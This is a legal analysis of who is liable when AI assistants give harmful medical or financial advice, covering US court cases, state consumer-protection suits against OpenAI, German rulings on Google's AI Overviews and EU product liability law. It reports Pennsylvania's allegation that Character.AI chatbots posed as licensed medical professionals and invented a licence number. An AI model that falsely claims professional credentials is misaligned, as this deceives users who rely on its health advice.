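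*Garcia* tested product liability against a chatbot's design before Winters's case did, although ArentFox Schiff suggests that Winters's may be the first to do so. *Garcia* involved a different kind of harm. Later rulings in the ChatGPT cases have been mostly procedural. In one, a judge let a suit over a murder and suicide continue without settling whether ChatGPT is a product (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

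### Section 230 and rewritten web pages

Section 230 protects online services from liability for publishing other people's information, but not for publishing information they are responsible, even "in part", for creating. Under this rule, Google is not liable for linking to a blog with false advice about ibuprofen.

Courts have extended the protection beyond plain links. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's preview of a search result ran together two unrelated court cases, so that the words "indecency with a child" appeared next to a man's name. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because its software had only made automated edits to other people's text. The protection can also defeat claims about a company's own advertising if the harm came from other people's content. In 2026 a judge dismissed claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe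 when it contained cryptocurrency scams, though the plaintiffs may try again (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*).

A search-grounded assistant goes further than Google's preview did. Suppose a blogger writes, "Ibuprofen doesn't affect blood pressure tablets", and the assistant tells the woman from the earlier example, "Yes, your dad can take it." The assistant has applied the blogger's general claim to her father and produced a sentence that no website contains.

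The most useful test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a federal appeals court asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Under that test, the AI company has a plausible defence for a source error but not for a writing error, because in a source error its system only rephrased the blogger's falsehood.

Section 230 normally protects leaving things out as ordinary editing. But the *Roommates* judges said that an editor who removes the word "not" from "did not steal the artwork" would lose protection. An assistant that drops "unless he takes a diuretic" from a page about ibuprofen may have done much the same thing.

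Section 230 should be a weaker defence against Winters. If ChatGPT wrote its answers without searching, OpenAI would struggle to name anyone else who had provided them. OpenAI could argue that everything a model writes derives from other people's text, but so does most of what doctors and journalists write. The defendants in *Garcia* had not raised a Section 230 defence in the motion the judge decided, although ArentFox Schiff report that she rejected one. She did reject, for the time being, their argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

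### Practising medicine without a licence

California prohibits anyone without a medical licence from practising medicine. Winters uses this law to claim negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law creates a presumption of carelessness. He must show that OpenAI broke the law, that this caused his injury, and that the law exists to prevent such injuries and protect people like him. OpenAI could then try to prove that it took reasonable care.

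He alleges conduct that resembles practising medicine: ChatGPT named a condition, told him when to take the sedating drug hydroxyzine, and approved combining two antidepressants without suggesting that he ask a pharmacist. California lets unlicensed alternative practitioners offer some treatments if they disclose that they have no licence, but his lawyers argue that OpenAI does not qualify. OpenAI can respond that it gave information to someone who asked for it, and that a licensing law broad enough to cover ChatGPT would also cover many books and websites. It would probably also raise the First Amendment. It will want to know who prescribed the antidepressants, if he took them, because a doctor who saw him that June might have spotted the clots.

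His lawyers also rely on section 4999.9 of California's Business and Professions Code, a newer law that prohibits AI systems from using terms that indicate or imply that a licensed human professional is providing the advice. Timing is a serious problem for this part of the claim, because the law took effect on 1 January 2026, more than five months after the embolism, and California courts presume that new laws do not apply to past conduct. Rosenthal would face the same objection because his crisis was also in 2025. The epilepsy case may be different because the woman died in 2026, but her parents would need to show that the relevant conversations took place after the law took effect.

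They would also have to show that ChatGPT implied it was a licensed person. Winters's lawyers infer this from its confident tone and its use of his medical history. This inference is weak, because many people without licences sound confident about medicine, and Winters knew he was talking to software.

Pennsylvania has a simpler case against Character.AI. In May 2026 its Department of State sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had presented themselves as licensed medical professionals and that one had made up a licence number. The state does not have to argue over whether the chatbots were practising medicine or only giving information, or find a patient whom the advice injured. It is not known whether the chatbots searched the web, but that hardly matters to a charge about false credentials. A law against posing as a doctor does not protect people from software that makes clear it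 is an AI and then gives them a dangerous dose.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian tribunal more readily held a company responsible in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot linked to a page stating this. It is unknown whether the chatbot retrieved that page before answering.

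Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from avoiding liability by claiming that an AI caused harm autonomously, so a developer would have trouble making a similar argument there.

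The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have read the linked page, because he had no reason to think that one part of Air Canada's website was more reliable than another. AI companies make a similar argument when they advise users to check citations. Their argument is more persuasive, because a ChatGPT citation usually leads to somebody else's website and OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's answer may differ from the cited page.

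Moffatt's case was easier than Winters's in almost every respect. He was buying a ticket from the company whose chatbot he asked, and his question was about that company's own rules, which only the company could know for certain. His loss was the difference between two fares, so there was no dispute about what would have happened to his health without the advice. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would fit a bank's chatbot that misstates the bank's fees, or a pharmacy's chatbot that gives the wrong dose for a medicine the pharmacy sells. Winters was also a customer, having paid for a ChatGPT subscription from June 2025, but the subscription was not for medical care, as OpenAI will insist.

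## US states' consumer protection suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection law by presenting ChatGPT as safe when it knew of serious risks. Unlike Winters, who has to prove that ChatGPT's advice caused his injury, the states mainly have to prove that OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT were likely to mislead people. No court is known to have decided any of the eight cases by early December.

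### What the states allege

The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also make claims about children's safety and about OpenAI's AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, according to Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026). Iowa's lawyers cite an earlier suit by parents who say their son died after ChatGPT told him a combination of drugs was safe. This appears to be the Sam Nelson case.

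It is unknown whether ChatGPT searched the web in the medical conversations the states object to. This matters less than it would in a negligence case, because the states are mainly challenging what OpenAI told the public.

All eight suits allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. Nebraska claims the company misled people into believing that ChatGPT puts safety first (KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026)). Florida's June complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's phrase "Built with safety in mind", News From The States reports. Press accounts of the suits mention no numerical accuracy claim like the hallucination rate that Pieces advertised, so the states will have to show what people understood "safe" to mean.

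The attorneys general sued separately so that each could use their own state's law, and Nebraska's attorney general wanted a Nebraska jury to judge the harm to Nebraskans. OpenAI must now defend eight cases, and winning one would not end the other seven. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) reports that Iowa and Kansas rely on general consumer protection statutes. Nebraska and Arkansas also use newer laws about children online.

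OpenAI replied mainly by describing its protections for teenagers. It said no system can be perfect and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The published parts of its reply don't address medical advice. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, predicts that the company will argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis.

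Those arguments work better against claims about ChatGPT's answers than against claims about OpenAI's marketing, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. OpenAI could still argue that a research paper or an interview about safety is not advertising. But in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its factories could count as commercial speech, partly because the company had aimed them at customers.

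### How a deception claim works

Many states follow the test for deception that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out in a 1983 policy statement, though their statutes differ in wording. Under that test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices.

The claim can be express or implied. Suppose a company writes that "physicians helped us improve our health answers" but omits that its own tests found dangerous dosing errors. The sentence is true, but readers may conclude that doctors found the answers safe. A court would consider the overall impression the page leaves on an ordinary reader.

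The FTC considers it enough that the impression would mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber v. FTC* (1973), a federal appeals court suggested that 10% or 15% could suffice. If a company aims its claims at a particular group, the FTC considers how that group would understand them. Its policy statement gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially receptive to exaggerated claims of a cure. A state could make a similar argument about OpenAI, which called its January report on health use *AI as a Healthcare Ally* and then launched a dedicated health product.

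The FTC presumes that claims about health or safety matter to people's choices. Those choices include whether to buy a product and how to use it, so a claim could matter because it led someone to ask ChatGPT about a symptom instead of calling a doctor. But some state laws are narrower. The Kansas act covers soliciting or making sales and other dealings "for value", so OpenAI could argue that free accounts fall outside it. Kansas could reply that the company uses those accounts to sell subscriptions and advertising.

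OpenAI's best defence may be that its safety language is too vague to be false. Courts generally allow puffery, boasts that no reasonable person would treat as a factual promise. "Built with safety in mind" is close to puffery, since a company can have safety in mind and still build something dangerous. A statement that a named team tested a model for a certain period before release would be much easier to disprove. The outcome may therefore depend on how many specific claims the states can find.

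OpenAI's warnings about risk could help either side. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, criticised Sam Altman for telling Politico in October that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. OpenAI can cite such remarks as evidence that it has been open about the risks, while the states can argue that it was less frank with its customers.

### Proof without an injured patient

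Iowa's and Arizona's consumer fraud statutes apply whether or not anyone "has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged". Kansas law also doesn't require that a consumer was actually misled. If OpenAI told Iowans that it had thoroughly tested a model when it had not, and the claim was likely to mislead them about something that mattered, it would have broken Iowa's law even if every Iowan who used the model got good advice.

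A single dangerous answer about a drug combination can still help show that a safety claim was false, and an internal report about that answer can show that OpenAI knew. But a few bad answers would not disprove a modest claim, because a reasonably safe product can still sometimes fail. The states would do better to compare what OpenAI said about its testing with its internal records.

The states may also have to prove what OpenAI intended. In Iowa and Arizona, a company that leaves out an important fact breaks the law only if it intended people to rely on the omission. This is easier to prove than an intention to deceive, but a state does not have to prove it when the company has made a false statement.

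Arkansas is seeking $10,000 for each violation, and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The extra penalty requires evidence that someone was hurt. The state also seeks damages and repayments to users.

The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. For a misleading page that reached 20,000 people in Arkansas, the maximum basic penalty would be $200 million if the court counted each person and $10,000 if it counted the page once. Iowa allows up to $40,000 per violation, but under its statute, repeating the same conduct to more people does not by itself create more violations.

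The Platformer article describes New Mexico's case against Meta as the model for these suits. A jury there imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. New Mexico allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief.

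Courts can also order a company to change its practices. Arkansas wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. That order would do little for someone who asks an existing model about ibuprofen. An order banning unsupported safety claims, or requiring a visible warning on answers about doses, would help that person more and follow more directly from a finding of deception.

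### Whether a warning corrects the impression

In deception cases, American courts ask whether a notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" changed consumers' overall impression. They have no general rule that such a notice defeats the claim.

In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a company's mailing was deceptive even though its fine print was true. The company had mailed cheques for about $3.50 that looked like refunds or rebates. Fine print on the back disclosed that anyone who cashed one agreed to pay monthly for internet access. About 225,000 people and small businesses cashed one, and fewer than 1% ever logged on.

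The same court had ruled for Time in *Freeman v. Time* (1995). A man complained that a sweepstakes mailing had told him he was a winner. The court rejected his claim because the mailing said, in readable type right beside the promise, that he would win only if he held the winning number.

OpenAI's notice is closer to the one in *Freeman*, since it is short and appears on the same screen as the conversation. A disclaimer can clarify a claim, but it generally can't excuse a false one by contradicting it. OpenAI can reasonably cite "ChatGPT can make mistakes" in response to a complaint that it promised perfect accuracy. But the notice doesn't describe how OpenAI tested the model, so it would not correct a false claim about testing. It also doesn't indicate how serious the mistakes can be, and a user could take it as a warning about minor errors, such as wrong dates, and not about dangerous ones,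 such as wrong doses.

The FTC has found general warnings ineffective in health advertising. Companies selling diet products used to print "results not typical" beside stories of dramatic weight loss. FTC research found that many readers still expected similar results, and in 2009 the agency stopped treating the phrase as sufficient. Advertisers now generally have to disclose what results people can expect. The equivalent for a health assistant might be disclosing how often it gave dangerous advice in a realistic test.

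A state could test whether OpenAI's safety page misleads people even when they also see the notice. Researchers could show 500 people the safety page and the notice, and another 500 a neutral description of ChatGPT and the same notice. If 40% of the first group and 25% of the second concluded that ChatGPT is safe to rely on for questions about medicines, the safety page would have raised the share by about 15 percentage points, which is within the range the *Firestone* court considered.

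ChatGPT's answers can also weaken the notice. Winters's lawyers allege that ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor and later stopped doing so. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* also describes this change. A user used to that advice might take its absence to mean the problem is minor. The FCA wants clear and consistent disclaimers for money questions, and these would protect a company better if they appeared beside the answers they qualify.

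### California and the other states

Florida asked a court in September to halt ChatGPT's development while the state's case continues. The attorneys general in the October suits are all Republicans except Arizona's. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of endangering the public (KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026)). Its suit makes the campaign look less partisan. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

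California's deception claims could be expensive even though its maximum penalty is usually $2,500 per violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over marketing that misled doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 242,000 violations, which included brochures and other marketing materials. The state did not have to prove that any particular brochure had injured a patient.

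If California can show that OpenAI's safety statements were false, it could ask a court to use the same method to count each time the company communicated them. This is harder for web pages, because a visit doesn't show that the visitor read the claim.

### The Federal Trade Commission's position

The FTC enforces the federal ban on deceptive practices and can investigate companies, sue them and order them to stop. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if a company breaks an earlier order or certain rules. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main way of recovering consumers' money directly through federal court. The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower process, which requires evidence that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. State attorneys general can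 often seek penalties for a first violation, which makes their suits a greater financial threat to OpenAI than an ordinary FTC case.

The agency has examined ChatGPT before. In July 2023, news organisations reported that it was investigating whether OpenAI had harmed people through false statements about them or poor data security. Two years later, it had not brought a public case from that investigation. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and what they tell users and parents about the risks. The agency was collecting information and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. The inquiry focused on children and teenagers, not on the accuracy of medical or financial advice.

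The FTC's case against DoNotPay is a closer parallel. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in February 2025, the company paid $193,000 and must have evidence before claiming that its service performs like a professional. It is unknown whether the service searched the web. A company that advertised a "robot doctor" without such evidence would be in a similar position, but OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a doctor.

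The FTC's treatment of Workado's accuracy claims and Rytr's writing tool suggests that a case over a provably false statement by OpenAI about its safety testing would be the kind the agency still brings under the Trump administration, but a case over one wrong answer about a medicine would not.

### State disclosure laws

Some states have passed laws that require businesses to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Utah's law, amended in 2025, specifically covers health and money advice. Anyone who provides the services of a licensed occupation must prominently disclose the use of generative AI in high-risk interactions, such as those in which a person could reasonably rely on the AI's recommendation to make an important medical or financial decision. Other businesses must disclose it in a consumer transaction if a person clearly asks. The state can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation.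 A business can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by arguing that the AI made the misleading statement.

If the woman asking about ibuprofen and lisinopril lived in Utah and used a pharmacist's chatbot, the pharmacist would probably have to disclose that she was talking to AI. If she used ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to disclose this only if she asked, though she would already know. Neither business would have to tell her how often such answers are wrong or whether the assistant had searched for sources.

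Since 2025, California has required clinics and doctors' offices to label AI-written messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a human. The rule does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. These laws apply to people and organisations that already owe duties to patients, and mostly do not cover general-purpose assistants.

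### Federal efforts to override state laws

AI companies and their allies in Washington have tried to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI companies to alter truthful answers.

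An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress had not passed a general override by early December 2026. An FTC policy statement would not bind the courts, and it would be a poor argument against Utah's law because a company can disclose that a chatbot is AI without altering any truthful answer.

Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said in October that it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress. By his count, members had introduced more than 150 AI bills, and most had not received a committee vote.

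Even a successful override might not stop the states' suits. The House's 2025 ban would largely have spared general laws that treat AI like other products, and a statute against lying to customers applies to ChatGPT much as it does to other products. Congress would have to write a much broader override to protect a company that made false claims about its testing. The newer laws about children that Nebraska and Arkansas use would be at greater risk, although Trump's order proposed leaving state child-safety laws in place.

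## German rulings on AI Overviews and the EU's new product liability rules

While the American states are suing OpenAI over how it marketed ChatGPT, businesses in Germany have sued Google over the text of its AI Overviews. Three German regional courts ruled between September 2025 and June 2026, and they disagree about whether that text is Google's own statement or only a new way of presenting other people's pages. None of the claimants was a patient or a saver. Someone in the EU who falls ill after following an assistant's answer would more likely turn to the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

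### The surgeons who sued in Frankfurt

In July 2025, plastic surgeons asked the Frankfurt Regional Court for an urgent order against Google over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. The overview wrongly stated that surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body and move it outside. Surgeons actually cut the ligaments that hold it in place and leave the erectile tissue alone. The surgeons who sued argued that the description would scare off patients, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*. They also complained of falling clicks, heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports.

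They relied on competition law. Section 19 of the German competition act bans a dominant company from abusing its market power, and the EU's Digital Markets Act stops the largest platforms from ranking their own services above rivals' services.

The court dismissed the application on 10 September. The judges read the overview as a whole and thought readers would understand the operation correctly, because bullet points below the alarming sentence explained that surgeons loosen ligaments. The claim under the Digital Markets Act failed because the judges saw the overview as a search result, not a separate Google product.

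The judges thought, however, that an objectively wrong overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. They also thought health information must meet particularly strict standards of accuracy and clarity, which are standards they took from advertising law, and they doubted Google's claim that it has no influence over what its system writes. None of these views decided the case, so other courts may give them little weight.

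Competition law mainly protects businesses, so it is a poor tool for patients. But other courts could also read overviews as a whole, as the Frankfurt court did. If the woman read in an overview that her father could take ibuprofen with lisinopril, and the next line made an exception for people on diuretics, Google could cite the Frankfurt ruling in its defence. It could not cite the ruling for the liver test ranges that the Guardian found, because that overview left out the qualifications altogether.

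### Munich: Google's own statement

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court went much further (LG München I, 2026). Two companies in a Munich publishing group had objected to overviews about their online shop. When someone typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "Yes", accused the shop of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and connected it with two unrelated companies. Its first source, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers. This was a writing error, because the system applied the warning to the wrong company.

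The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and pointed them to an online form. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

The court held that the overviews were Google's own content. The overviews answered the question in their own words, grouped the accusations under new headings and added advice on what to do. They also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges reasoned that Google alone controls the algorithms, and that it could have checked the text against the linked pages without contacting anyone.

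Google argued that the links let readers see where the information comes from and check it. The judges replied that a speaker is not excused just because listeners could disprove the statement with more research. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article corrects it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to open every link. OpenAI also tells its users to check the sources, so this reasoning could weaken its position too.

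The court also gave the overview's opinions less protection as free speech, because an algorithm had produced them and Google was mainly pursuing its business interests. It accepted emailed copies and a printout as evidence that the overviews had appeared. This helps anyone with a complaint about an assistant, since the same question may get a different answer the next day.

The court banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awarded no damages, because the publishers had asked only for an urgent order. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. It also repeated its argument that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). No appeal ruling is known as of early December.

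### Berlin: a new format for search results

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume distributor argued that Google was infringing its trademarks because AI Overviews and AI Mode, when asked for cheap imitations of its brands, listed the sellers and linked to them.

Trademark law required the distributor to show that Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The judges held that Google had not. In their view, a reasonably attentive user understands that the AI summarises search results and does not expect Google to write its own content. They also held that Google does not control the summary's content, because it depends on what other people have published.

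The last point is hard to accept as an account of how overviews work. Google designs the system that selects the pages, and Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited fewer than half of the top five ordinary results. The judges may have meant something narrower, since they noted that the distributor had offered no evidence that Google favoured its advertisers.

The two rulings differ partly because the complaints differed. The Munich publishers complained of accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages, while the Berlin distributor objected to any mention of its brands, whatever the source. A court could follow the Berlin ruling when an overview accurately repeats a page and the Munich ruling when it contains a claim found on none of the linked pages. But the judges also disagreed about what an ordinary reader believes, and only a higher court can settle that disagreement.

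*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by the law firm Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach. The firm worries that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement would greatly expand liability and encourage companies to block too much. The Munich judges had considered a similar objection and found that Google had offered no evidence for it.

### What turns on who is speaking

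Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content is not liable for it until it learns that the content is illegal. In 2018, Germany's highest civil court similarly ruled that a search engine has to act only after someone reports a specific and obvious violation, because nobody could check the whole web in advance. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, these protections mostly do not apply if an AI answer is the provider's own statement, and the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood in the Munich case as ordinary, but the court's theory of liability as far from ordinary.

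The Munich judges also saw a gap in the older rule, which required Google to respond only to obvious violations. The publishers could not sue the websites Google had linked to, because those websites had never accused them, so under that rule they might have had no one to sue. This argument is strongest when the assistant introduces the error itself, because when it repeats a blogger's false claim about ibuprofen, the blogger is at least a possible defendant.

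The court left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains about it. It suggested that the duty might begin with a complaint, but said the duty should cover more than obvious violations. Such a rule would be acceptable for a falsely accused publisher, because removing the accusation prevents further damage to its reputation. But it would come too late for the first person who takes a wrong dose, and patients can't report an error they don't recognize.

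An AI company might also try to blame the user for the answer because they asked the question. In LG München I (2025), a copyright case about text a language model had memorised, the court held the model's operators responsible for what it produced in response to simple prompts. The model had not searched the web, and an appeal is pending. The woman's question about ibuprofen is also simple, so she should not be blamed for the answer.

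None of these rulings compensates an injured reader. Even if an answer counts as Google's own statement, the reader still needs a law that makes Google liable for damages.

### Software as a product

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985, which were written with physical goods in mind. It expressly covers software, whether it runs on a phone or on the company's servers, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A free assistant can also be covered if the company supplies it commercially, for example in return for personal data.

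The directive probably covers a model released in January 2027, but there may be disputes over older models. The company behind a model released in 2025 could argue that the old law applies unless a later update substantially changed the model.

As before, the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or, under the new rules, the safety that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presents the product, how people can be expected to use it and whether it keeps learning after release. OpenAI would point out that it tells users ChatGPT is not a doctor. The injured person could reply that medical use is easy to foresee, because OpenAI itself reports that more than 5% of messages are about health. According to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product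 safe.

The directive makes claims about software easier to prove in several ways, and proof is usually the hardest part of such a claim. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. Under the new rules, someone in his position could ask for the stored conversation, any pages the assistant had retrieved and the company's tests of similar questions.

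The court must presume that the product was defective if the company does not disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. So if a court decided that a health assistant was a medical device and that its maker had skipped the required assessment, a patient seeking compensation might not have to prove the defect.

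Courts must also presume causation when a product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the woman mentions her father's diuretic, an assistant still tells her that he can take ibuprofen for two weeks, and his kidneys fail. Kidney injury is a typical result of ignoring that combination, so the presumption of causation could help him once he has shown a defect. He would still need evidence that he took the tablets because of the answer.

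Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because someone else contributed to the harm, so a company whose assistant repeated a planted page could not reduce what it owes by blaming the blogger who wrote it. It could try to recover part of the money from the blogger afterwards. In the US, Section 230 might defeat a claim against the company altogether.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The German cabinet approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act in December 2025. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and an injured person might have to seek compensation from the state. Great Britain is not bound by the directive and still applies its 1987 Act.

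### Newspaper column or faulty calculator?

All of this helps only if a wrong answer can count as a defect in the software. The main obstacle is *Krone*, the Court of Justice's 2021 ruling on a newspaper column about horseradish. The court reasoned that the column's advice was a service, separate from the printed newspaper. The advice concerned the use of horseradish and had no bearing on whether the newspaper itself was safe. The court added that other national rules, such as those on negligence, could still apply.

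An AI company can argue that a dosing answer is the same kind of thing, because it is text about another product, ibuprofen, and harms people only if they believe it and act on it. The new directive's preamble also supports the company, since it states that information, such as the contents of e-books, is not a product. It would be odd to hold a company strictly liable because its software wrote "take 800 mg every four hours" when a publisher could print the same sentence without strict liability.

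The injured person can reply that the newspaper itself worked properly, because its paper and ink would have carried a correct column just as well. When an assistant gives a wrong dose, the software itself has failed at the task people use it for. Few people would doubt that an app that miscalculates insulin doses is defective, even though it only shows the patient a number. The preamble also treats live traffic data as part of a navigation system, even though the data are only information and the driver decides where to turn.

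The reply seems stronger for some errors than for others. If an assistant accurately repeats a false web page, it resembles the newspaper, although the claimant could still argue that the system for selecting pages was defective. If it misreads a correct label or miscounts the tablets taken by the man with toothache, it resembles the calculator. An omission could resemble either. The missing warning about diuretics looks like a software fault if the assistant had a correct page but left out the warning, or if the company never designed it to ask about other medicines.

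The Munich ruling could help either party here. The company could cite the finding that an overview is a statement, since statements are information. The injured person could cite the finding that the overview is the output of an algorithm the company controls. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide, and a suitable case may take years to reach it.

### Injury and lost savings

Even if an answer can be a defect, the directive provides compensation only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to private property and data, and financial losses that result from these. Its preamble excludes purely financial loss.

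| What happens after a wrong answer | Can the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Ibuprofen damages a man's kidneys | Yes |
| He loses wages while in hospital | Yes, because the loss follows from the injury |
| An assistant deletes a family's photographs | Yes, as loss of data |
| A saver loses €5,000 in an unsuitable fund | No |
| A woman pays €6,000 too much tax on her pension | No |

The exclusion has some logic, because product liability is about safety, and strict liability for investment losses could make an assistant's maker pay whenever markets fell. But the exclusion also covers losses unrelated to markets, such as tax paid unnecessarily. A saver who became clinically depressed after losing money might be able to claim for the illness but not for the savings, and a court may well doubt that the defect caused the illness.

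### Unfair commercial practices

For money questions, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more promising because it does not require an injury. It resembles the American laws on deceptive practices. Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair commercial practices access to remedies, including compensation.

In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court of Justice held that one false statement to one customer could be a misleading practice, even if the company had made an honest mistake. A Hungarian cable company had given a customer the wrong end date for the period his bill covered, and he paid two providers for the same few days as a result. A bank whose chatbot misstated the bank's own fees would be in a similar position.

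The directive may not cover OpenAI when ChatGPT misdescribes somebody else's fund, because it applies only to conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. A saver could argue that the answer is itself the service OpenAI supplies. OpenAI could reply that it was not promoting the fund, and the Berlin ruling supports that reply. In that case, the perfume distributor had also sued under Germany's unfair competition law, and the judges held that unpaid mentions promoted the imitation perfumes only incidentally.

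As in the US, a company's false claims about its own assistant are easier to challenge. A consumer association could seek an order to stop them and, unlike the perfume distributor, would not have to be a competitor of the company. An individual saver would still have to show that such a claim led to their loss.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Savers might also have benefited from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 for claims based on fault, such as negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's proven fault led to the AI's output, but the claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the loss.

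The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The loss to consumers is limited, because the proposal would have made existing claims easier to prove without creating new ones. A general-purpose assistant answering an ordinary money question would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the disclosure rules would not have applied. As the Munich judges noted, the EU's AI Act lets people complain to a regulator but leaves compensation to other laws.

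National law therefore decides most claims for lost money, and it varies widely. Suppose savers in Paris and Berlin each lose €5,000 after following the same careless answer. French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, and makes no general exception for purely financial loss. German law protects health and property against carelessness, but generally not money alone. Under the German Civil Code, a person who gives advice is liable for the results only if a contract, a wrongful act or another law makes them so. A paid subscription would improve the Berlin saver's chances because it is a contract, but the saver would still have to show that OpenAI had promised more than a general assistant that can make mistakes.
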